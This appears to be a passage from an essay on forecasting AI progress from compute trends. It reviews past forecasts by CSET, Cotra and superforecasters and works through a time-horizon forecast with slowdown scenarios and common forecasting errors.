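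CSET also had evidence that the trend had already broken. GPT-3 had fallen below the trend line. Nvidia researchers had published a plan to train a trillion-parameter model, but even if they had released it in October 2021, it would have been about a year behind the trend. CSET therefore wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun".

The forecast that growth would slow was right. Its chip calculation implies that the old trend would have reached a training run of about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2025. The largest known run by then used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less.

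Their forecast of what would follow was less accurate. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on large increases in compute. Efficiency improved, but training compute also kept growing about 5× a year. The largest known run used about 140 times as much compute as the trillion-parameter model they used as an example.

Lohn and Musser were pessimistic partly because thousands of chips are hard to coordinate. Processors have to exchange results during training, and at a large enough scale these exchanges congest the network. They cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the training of transformers over many more chips. The largest system Lohn and Musser described used 4,480 GPUs, but by 2024 developers were building systems with about 100,000. Coordination was a real engineering problem, but nobody had shown that it limited systems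 to any particular size.

Their estimate for the next large model was much closer. They imagined GPT-4 as 100 times the size of GPT-3 and calculated that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 actually used about half that. They based the estimate on the known relationship between a model's size and the compute it needs, so it didn't depend on whether or how the old trend would end.

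### Cotra's forecast of transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this period. In 2020 she estimated when someone could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, or AI that would profoundly change the economy. She guessed the compute required from biological comparisons, such as the human brain's computation. She then projected how much effective compute developers could afford from spending on the training run, operations per dollar and the gain from better algorithms.

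Her median date was about 2050. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, all three inputs followed logistic curves, so she did assume growth would slow. But the ceilings were mostly far away. Operations per dollar would level off only after another million-fold gain, around 2100, and spending could rise to 1% of the output of the largest economy. These ceilings had little effect on her forecasts for the first five years, which depended on the growth rates she chose.

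**Operations per dollar.** The price of computing had fallen tenfold every four years over a long period, but more recently a tenfold fall had taken about twelve years. Cotra thought the recent trend was probably more informative, but was reluctant to extend it for several times as long as the older one had lasted. She assumed prices would halve every 2.5 years, which means a tenfold fall in a little over eight years.

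Cotra's compromise between the slow and fast rates did fairly well. Nvidia's GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, which came out about nine years earlier, in 2016. Over nine years, Cotra's rate gives 12-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of three. The slow rate gives 5.6-fold growth, too low by a factor of nearly seven, and the fast rate gives 178-fold, too high by a factor of nearly five. The comparison is rough, because the slow trend came from 32-bit operations and Epoch AI's 37-fold figure includes the gain from circuits built for AI. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for leading chips, 30% a year, is very close to Cotra's 32%.

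Her explanation for the growth has been less accurate so far. She described how operations per dollar could rise 144-fold in about 20 years: 3-fold from better transistors, 6-fold from designs suited to deep learning, and 2-fold from each of three economic changes. For two of those changes, she assumed that slower progress would let chip makers spread their costs over more years and charge less. Instead, Nvidia has kept about three-quarters of its revenue as gross margin.

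Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. A review of her inputs, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, gives $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and an Epoch AI estimate of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022. A comment on the forum essay *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

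Her figures were therefore about four times too high in 2020 and two and a half times too high in 2025. Her growth rate was close, at about 2.2× a year over those five years, while the costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 imply 2.4×. She had expected unreleased models to cost two to eight times as much as public ones, so her forecast might look better if developers published more about them.

Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, doubling about every two years until 2040. It is too early to judge that part of the forecast from the cost of single training runs, but total spending on compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing 3× to 4× a year in 2026.

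In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of the number of operations a dollar would buy in 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists three corrections behind the change. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid only a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers kept their chips busy half the time, not a third of the time as she had assumed. Together they multiply the estimate by 6 to 13.5.

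Undoing them gives roughly 3 to 6 × 10^17 operations per dollar for the original 2020 forecast. At that rate, a $1 billion run in 2025 would have used 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run by the end of that year used about 5 × 10^26. Cotra's forecast of physical compute was almost exactly right because her overestimate of spending offset her underestimate of what the money would buy. Correcting only the hardware figure would have made her forecast of total compute less accurate.

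Cotra expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on which biological comparison she used. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts her forecast at about 30% growth a year and actual growth at 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth gives a 3.7-fold gain, while tripling each year gives a 243-fold gain. On these figures, she underestimated effective compute in 2025 by a factor of about 65.

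Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The amount fell 44-fold over seven years, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a system that didn't exist. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

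Simply extending the 16-month trend would have done better, giving a 13-fold gain over five years instead of 3.7-fold, but even that is 18 times too low. Astral Codex Ten attributes the remaining gap to the choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with few simple improvements left, and methods have improved faster on harder tasks. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, since such a gain would not show up in a study that holds performance at AlexNet's level.

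Lohn and Musser used the same image-recognition evidence. They compared a 25-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018 with a 300,000-fold increase in compute, and concluded that better algorithms could not make up for slower compute growth. They may still be right, but this benchmark could have led them to underestimate progress in algorithms too.

The outcome is itself an estimate, and Whitfill and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.9× to 37× a year. At 1.9×, Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress over five years would have been too low by a factor of about 7 rather than 65, which would still be her largest error among the three inputs.

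### Whether faster algorithms explain the missed date

It is less clear how much this error contributed to Cotra's late median date. Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to present expectations. It cites a recalculation of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on her work and added the effect of AI on its own development. With Epoch AI's numbers, the recalculated model gives a date of about 2030 for AI that can do all human work.

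*Takeoff speeds update*, which makes a recalculation of this kind, separates two changes.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12× a year, not 2.5× | Late 2034 |
| Full automation needs 5,000 times less compute | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date by about six years, while the lower compute requirement moves it by eight when applied alone. A forecaster who corrected only the growth rates would still have expected full automation in the mid-2030s. The essay based the lower requirement on a guess that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure it described as hard to test.

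Others also think the compute requirement mattered more than algorithmic progress. One critic, commenting on the review of Cotra's inputs, wrote that it was by far the most important number in her model, and that replacing it with his own estimate moved the median to about 2030. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* calls it the hard part of the problem and argues that Cotra got it seriously wrong. But nobody can measure the compute needed for transformative AI until somebody builds it. Among the inputs that can already be compared with outcomes, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was the least accurate, but it may not have caused the largest error in the forecast date.

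The range of dates was also too narrow. Cotra's preferred inputs gave only an 8% chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributed this to her use of single rates for algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, instead of a range for each. A range for algorithmic progress that included 2× or 3× a year would have given earlier dates more weight. It would also have shown how much the forecast depended on one study of image recognition.

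### Superforecasters and the cost of training

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Either 31 or 32 of them answered each question that overlapped with Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar compared their answers with Cotra's.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
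|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Time for spending on it to double after that | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the compute needed for a task to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

GPT-4 had already exceeded the forecasters' spending forecast when they made it, but OpenAI had not yet released the model and the forecasters could not have known its cost. GPT-4.5 then cost more than ten times their median for 2024. According to another comment on the review of Cotra's inputs, their median for 2030 was only $100 million.

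Many of the superforecasters had started from the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. This amounted to assuming a severe slowdown, since spending had been growing two- or threefold each year. A constant-rate forecast would have been much closer. By 2022 researchers had estimated that training compute doubled every six months. If the price of compute halved every 2.5 years, spending would have grown about 3× a year. Extending that rate from GPT-3's $4.6 million gives about $680 million at the end of 2024, compared with about $400 million for GPT-4.5.

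One commenter defended the superforecasters by pointing out that the tournament took place before ChatGPT came out and before Microsoft's largest investments in OpenAI. But Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in the company in 2019, and GPT-3 had shown that larger models worked better. Even without foreseeing ChatGPT, forecasters had reason to doubt that spending would suddenly stop rising.

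The participants' hardware forecasts were also too pessimistic. They expected 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar in 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already 4.2 × 10^18. Part of the gap comes from the question, which asked for retail prices when large companies pay much less. But some participants used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

Their forecast of algorithmic progress was more accurate than Cotra's. They expected the compute needed for image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI estimated from past data that it halved every nine months. They were forecasting only image recognition, so they had less reason than Cotra to assume progress would be slower than the measured rate.

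The tournament's experts did not clearly do better. Their forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, but gave similar results when Hadshar entered them into Cotra's model. Too few AI specialists answered for Hadshar to analyse them separately, so the expert figures also include forecasts from people who study other risks, such as biosecurity and nuclear weapons. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050.

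### Levelling off that came later than forecast

Some official bodies have repeated a mistake similar to the superforecasters' over many years. According to Astral Codex Ten's essay on sigmoids, the International Energy Agency predicted in edition after edition of its yearly outlook that the amount of solar capacity added each year would level off or even fall, but deployment kept growing at about the same rate.

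When the same amount is added every year, the total grows by a smaller percentage each year, so the agency was projecting a large slowdown in every forecast. Extending the recent growth rate would have been more accurate.

United Nations projections of birth rates made a similar error in the other direction. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, successive projections showed the decline slowing soon, but it continued. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. The decline must slow eventually, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but forecasters couldn't tell from this when it would.

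The essay charts both records but doesn't measure the errors, so the charts are evidence of the direction of the mistakes but not their size. It puts them alongside the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. With a long series of forecasts, unlike a single one, forecasters can check whether they keep missing in the same direction. If they do, they should change the assumption that causes the error instead of applying it again from a new starting point.

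### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

| Forecast | Slowdown assumed? | What happened | Compared with extending the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1975: transistor density doubles every two years | Yes | Roughly correct for decades | Much better |
| Clock speed, extended from 2000 as an illustration | No | 13 times lower than projected by 2010 | This was the old rate |
| Brockman, 2018: training compute keeps doubling every 3.5 months for five years | No | About 1,000 times lower than projected | This was the old rate |
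| Carey, 2018: the same trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years | Yes | It ended almost immediately, but not for lack of money | Better |
| CSET, 2022: the trend ends and progress turns to efficiency | Yes | It had ended, but compute still grew about 5× a year | Better than 11× a year, worse than 4× to 5× |
| Cotra, 2020: operations per dollar grow 1.32× a year | Only in the long run | About 1.3× to 1.5× | Better than either past rate |
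| Cotra, 2020: a $1 billion training run in 2025 | Only after 2025 | About $400 million | Much better than the cost trend of 2018, which passes $1 trillion by 2025 |
| Cotra, 2020: algorithms improve about 1.3× a year | Yes | About 3× | Worse; the old rate was about 1.7× |
| Superforecasters, 2022: a $35 million training run by the end of 2024 | Yes | About $400 million | Much worse |

Forecasters did better when they could name a limit on the quantity they were forecasting and calculate when growth would reach it. Carey and CSET could do this for the cost of training because it had been growing so fast that a tenfold error in the maximum budget moved their dates by only about a year. The same calculation is less precise today. If spending grows 2.4× a year, a tenfold error moves the date by 2.6 years, so forecasters need a much better estimate of what investors will pay.

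Even a well-calculated limit gives only the latest date at which a trend can end. CSET had stronger evidence for an early slowdown because new models had fallen below the trend line. Neither Carey nor CSET had a comparable basis for forecasting growth after the break, and both expected compute to matter less than it did.

Most of the slowdown forecasts that failed were not based on such a limit. The superforecasters chose a modest multiplier, and Cotra reduced a measured rate because she expected the real task to be harder than the benchmark. Her argument was reasonable, but it didn't specify how large the reduction should be, so she had to guess. Forecasts that assumed a constant rate failed when a physical limit was close, as with clock speed, or when the rate came from a short series ending in an exceptional model.

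These cases can't show how often slowdown forecasts succeed. People remember them because they were influential or badly wrong, and several are about the same trend in training compute. Estimating a success rate requires a sample chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. Farmer and Lafond's tests on technology costs come closer to using such a sample, and they gave little support for assuming a slowdown within about a decade.

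## Revising an AI forecast step by step

When there is news about computing power, a forecaster first has to decide whether it moves AI dates earlier or later, and then by how much. The direction isn't always obvious. In 2018 OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every three and a half months, and presented this as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. Many readers concluded that such systems would arrive sooner, but Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the finding could just as easily mean they would arrive later.

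### Garfinkel's argument and the reply

Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that people had already seen how much AI had improved. If compute had grown faster than they believed, each increase in compute must have produced less progress than they had thought. For example, someone might have assumed that training compute doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law. According to OpenAI's figures, it doubled about seven times as often, so each doubling had produced only about a seventh as much progress as they had assumed.

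Faster growth was also harder to sustain, because it would reach the limits on money sooner. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, before it had got as far as people hoped. He pointed out that researchers in other fields usually treat fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they discover new drugs at a steady rate although their research spending grows exponentially. Anyone who treats the same pattern as good news in AI needs to explain why.

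Garfinkel considered one argument that faster growth in compute would bring human-level AI closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. It assumes that AI needs a certain amount of compute to match the human brain, and that reaching that amount is nearly enough to produce human-level AI. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for every step. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, whose compute would matter less if progress depended on what was available to a typical talented researcher.

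*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, replied with the equation capability = compute × algorithms. If compute is higher than we thought, either capability is also higher or algorithms are worse than we thought. Garfinkel's reading assumes that we can observe capability accurately. The post said we can't, which left some room to revise capability upwards, but agreed that the default should be to revise algorithms downwards.

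In reply to a commenter, the author said that Garfinkel would be right if there were a trustworthy measure of progress towards human-level AI, and if people had known AI's level and rate of improvement on it before OpenAI's finding. METR's time horizon is closer to such a measure than anything available in 2019, so Garfinkel's argument is stronger today, at least for software tasks.

The post's other objection was that compute might pass the brain's level before growth slowed. At an estimated 10^16 operations a second, 18 years of a brain's activity takes about 10^25 operations. The author expected a training run of that size within five years even if growth slowed, and GPT-4's training run used about twice that in 2022. The largest known run has since passed the equivalent of 300 years of brain activity. The compute forecast was good, but passing these milestones did not by itself produce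 human-level AI. The author had allowed that developers might then have to wait for better algorithms.

Garfinkel was right that the growth OpenAI had measured was unsustainable, since the trend ended almost immediately. It is less clear whether AI progress then fell short of expectations. METR's time horizon has grown at least exponentially since 2019, but the series doesn't go back far enough to show whether progress was faster before then.

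ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, made a similar comparison. He had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Developers did scale both up, but there was no very large jump. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up and was still evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, because those forecasts had predicted an even larger effect from the extra compute.

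### Three kinds of news

Whitfill and colleagues turn their proportional rule into a forecast with the formula

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth),

where every growth rate is logarithmic. A report that "compute growth is slower" could refer to the past or the future, and the effect on the forecast depends on which.

Suppose researchers discover that compute had been growing 3× a year, not 4×. The time horizon grew just as fast as before, so each unit of compute growth must have produced 26% more horizon growth than we thought. If the forecaster was extending the compute trend, expected future growth also drops to 3×, so the two corrections cancel and the forecast stays the same. If the forecaster instead relies on construction plans that still imply 4× a year, the horizon should grow 26% faster than previously expected. Slower past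 growth also means that compute is further from any given limit. This is Garfinkel's argument in reverse, and it gives no reason to move AI forecasts later.

The forecaster's decision is harder if compute growth has slowed but AI progress hasn't. The slowdown may not have had time to take effect, in which case the forecaster should keep the original forecast and wait. Alternatively, another source of progress may have replaced compute, or each unit of compute may now be producing more. Only these last two explanations justify expecting less delay from future slowdowns.

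These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as the dispute over Anthropic's recent progress shows. That progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimates of the new rate range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

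Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI assistance deserves less than half the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Faster growth in compute for experiments could then explain much of the acceleration, even if training compute grew no faster than before. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. In Tadepalli's model, 12 times as much labour with no extra compute would make software progress only 3.9 times as fast.

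Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway. The answer matters a lot to a forecast because, if Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow AI progress even at a company whose researchers get a great deal of help from AI.

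If a cut in spending plans or a power shortage is expected to slow future compute growth, the past relationship between compute and progress doesn't change. The forecaster lowers future compute growth in the formula, which moves the predicted dates for AI milestones later. The worked example below covers this case.

### A worked forecast

This example illustrates the method and is not a prediction. The starting point is a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on 1 July 2026, about as long as METR's tests could reliably measure at the time. The goal is to calculate when the horizon will reach 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time human work. The example assumes that compute grows 3.55× a year until January 2029 and 1.4× a year afterwards, the two rates in Nesov's forecast. It also assumes that when compute growth slows, the horizon's growth rate falls immediately and in the same proportion.

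The horizon has to double log₂(10,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 9.3 times. After the slowdown, its growth rate is

ρ = log 1.4 ÷ log 3.55 ≈ 0.27

of what it was before. The table uses two starting rates, a doubling every four months, as in recent estimates, and one every seven months, as in METR's original trend since 2019.

| Step | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the old trend | August 2029 | December 2031 |
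| Doublings by January 2029 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Horizon in January 2029 | 2,900 hours | 310 hours |
| Doublings still needed | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Doubling time after the slowdown | 15 months | 26 months |
| Date with the slowdown | March 2031 | December 2039 |
| Delay | 20 months | 8 years |

The same slowdown causes a delay nearly five times as long when the initial doubling time is seven months instead of four. Most of the growth in the four-month case has happened by January 2029, but more than half is still to come in the slower case, and it all happens at the reduced rate.

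A formula gives the same dates. If b is the date on the old trend and s is the date of the slowdown, then

new date = s + (b − s) ÷ ρ.

With ρ at 0.27, each month of delay in the old-trend date delays the new date by 3.8 months. Adding one month to the starting doubling time delays the old-trend date by 9.3 months and the new date by 35 months. Starting the slowdown a month earlier delays the new date by 2.8 months, whatever the starting rate.

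Small disagreements about the current rate can therefore shift the forecast date by years. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That alone moves the date from May 2035 to February 2032, although the models themselves had not changed.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human time for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon in July 2026 was 2.3 times longer or shorter than 16 hours, the March 2031 date would move about 18 months earlier or later. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people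 on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

The forecaster also has to decide whether the 10,000 hours refers to METR's tasks or to ordinary research tasks. Naam calculates that the real internal tasks OpenAI's models complete at 80% reliability are about 1/33 as long as estimates based on METR's tasks suggest. If a gap of that size also applies at 50% reliability and never closes, the horizon on ordinary research tasks needs five more doublings to reach 10,000 hours. At the reduced rate, these take over six years, which moves the date from March 2031 to the summer of 2037.

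The current rate may not last until the slowdown either. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If the doubling time rose from four months to seven in January 2027, and compute growth slowed in 2029 as before, the forecast date would be July 2038, only a year and a half earlier than if the horizon had been doubling every seven months all along.

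### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below the second changes one assumption from the main case and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | August 2029 | December 2031 |
| Main case | March 2031 | December 2039 |
| AI progress slows two years after compute | August 2029 | June 2034 |
| Half of horizon growth depends on compute | December 2029 | August 2033 |
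| Compute slows in January 2028 | January 2034 | October 2042 |

If slower compute growth takes two years to affect AI progress, then with four-month doublings the horizon reaches 10,000 hours before the slowdown affects it, so there is no delay. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a similar lag, writing that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. But progress could start to slow before the change is obvious, so assuming a two-year lag followed by a sudden drop probably underestimates the delay.

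If **only half of the horizon's growth depends on compute** and the other half continues at its old rate, overall growth drops to 63% of its old rate instead of 27%. This case is most plausible if the horizon is doubling every four months. Growth in compute might then account for the old seven-month trend and another, lasting source for the additional speed, in which case 57% of present growth would depend on compute. If the horizon is doubling every seven months, there is no additional speed to explain, so there is less reason to assume weak dependence. Even with four-month doublings, the other source may be AI systems doing research, which would also slow because they run on chips.

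If the slowdown starts a year earlier, both forecast dates become 2.8 years later. An earlier start is worth considering because Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that long construction times will slow investment before money runs out. But that argument implies a milder slowdown, to about 2.1× a year on the figures given earlier. If growth fell to 2.1× in January 2028, the dates would be September 2030 and September 2034, both earlier than in the main case. A forecaster who combines the early start from one source with the severe drop from another will get a much longer delay than either source supports.

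The slowdown may also be gradual. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, predicts that growth will taper off between 2026 and 2030, after which compute for the main stage of training will grow little faster than price-performance. If the growth rate falls evenly over a period and the milestone comes after it ends, the milestone's date is the same as if the rate had dropped suddenly at the midpoint. A taper from January 2027 to January 2031 therefore gives the same dates as the main case. A taper from July 2026 to July 2030 has its midpoint six months earlier, so it moves the March 2031 date to August 2032.

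Growth after the slowdown could also be higher than 1.4× a year. At 1.55×, the rate Nesov and one of his commenters roughly agreed on, the main-case dates become September 2030 and June 2037. This difference in growth rate would be hard to detect in a year or two of data, but it moves the seven-month forecast by two and a half years.

### Weighting the scenarios and reporting a range

The forecaster now has ten dates and needs to give each a probability. For illustration, suppose they give a 60% chance to four-month doublings and 40% to seven-month ones, and give the five rows of the table 20%, 20%, 25%, 20% and 15%, in order. Each date's probability is the product of its two weights, so the main case with four-month doublings gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

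Adding up the probabilities in order of date gives a 39% chance that the horizon reaches 10,000 hours by the end of 2030, 59% by the end of 2032 and 86% by the end of 2035. The median is March 2031 and the average is November 2032. The average is later because the latest dates are much further from the median than the earliest ones. Adding a small chance that growth almost stops would make the average much later still, so the median and a range are more useful.

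The median looks more precise than it is. The total probability reaches only 51% in March 2031, so removing two percentage points from the earlier dates would move the median to December 2031. Giving probabilities for several fixed years avoids this problem, and people can check those probabilities as the years pass.

An 80% range runs from August 2029 to December 2039, but even that is too narrow. August 2029 is the earliest date in the table because none of the scenarios includes faster growth. If the true starting horizon was 2.3 times longer, the earliest date would be March 2029 even without faster growth. A forecaster who takes the software feedback loop seriously should add a scenario for it instead of considering only slower compute growth.

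Multiplying the weights also assumes that the starting rate is independent of the other assumptions. This is doubtful, because partial dependence is more plausible when progress is fast. A more careful forecaster would choose separate weights for the two columns. Reporting the forecast in both columns before combining them also lets readers who disagree about the current rate see how much of their disagreement comes from that rate.

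When new evidence arrives, the forecaster should change the weight or input it affects. If another year of reliable measurements showed doublings every four months, the seven-month column would lose most of its weight. An order for a much larger data centre would make the January 2028 slowdown less likely.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Some forecasters take the growth rate of price-performance, about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and use it for total computing power, which leaves out growth in spending. In the worked example, this would make the slowdown begin in July 2026 instead of January 2029 and move the four-month date from March 2031 to February 2038. This error shows up as a forecast of compute for the next year or two that is well below what companies have already ordered.

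Forecasters can also easily count the same slowdown twice. Someone who expects compute to slow might choose the seven-month doubling time to be cautious and then apply the 2029 slowdown as well. The date moves from March 2031 to December 2039, even though the forecaster had only one reason for caution. The seven-month rate is reasonable if the recent acceleration seems temporary or unreliable, but not as an allowance for the later slowdown, which the calculation already includes.

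A forecaster can also count a slowdown twice when using past data. Suppose compute growth halved two years ago and the horizon's doubling time has since gone from four months to eight. A forecaster who measures the eight-month trend and then halves its growth rate because compute has slowed will predict sixteen-month doublings, even though compute growth has not slowed again. To avoid this, the forecaster has to measure past horizon growth and past compute growth in Whitfill and colleagues' formula over the same period, apart from any lag. If the forecast bends sharply downwards on the day it starts, when nothing is due to change, the forecaster has probably counted something twice.

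Forecasters can also change a trend's growth rate because of one or two new data points. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The previous best model had reached about five hours only two and a half months earlier. These two points imply a doubling time of about two months.

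But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the earlier model's horizon were known exactly, growth between the two could have been anything from almost nothing to a doubling every three weeks. Cotra said she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Her revision was reasonable because there had already been signs of faster growth, but the two points alone would not have justified a new growth rate. A quick test is to remove the newest point and refit the curve. If the bend disappears, the forecaster should widen the range and wait for more data before changing the central forecast.

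Finally, forecasters sometimes treat an eventual limit, such as the supply of training text, as if it were close. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read) if it has the sparse design that many developers now prefer. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, whose developers disclosed their token counts, used only 36 and 40 trillion. A forecaster could wrongly conclude from this gap that progress must stop almost immediately.

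Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by training on it more than once. One experiment found that repeating data about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new data, and that up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Nesov estimates that a training run of the size he projects for 2028 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times. He expects that much repetition to work poorly. A shortage of text gradually lowers the benefit of extra compute, but it does not end progress on a particular date. If the amount of text needed grows from 400 trillion to 1,400 trillion tokens in two years, finding twice as much usable text postpones the shortage by about 13 months. Developers can also use the compute for other kinds of training, such as video or reinforcement learning.

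A forecaster who names a limit should also say how far away it is, how fast growth is approaching it, and what happens when growth reaches it. The forecaster should also say which part of the calculation the limit affects. A shortage of electricity slows the growth of compute, but a shortage of training text reduces what each additional unit of compute can achieve, so the forecast should change even if compute grows as planned.
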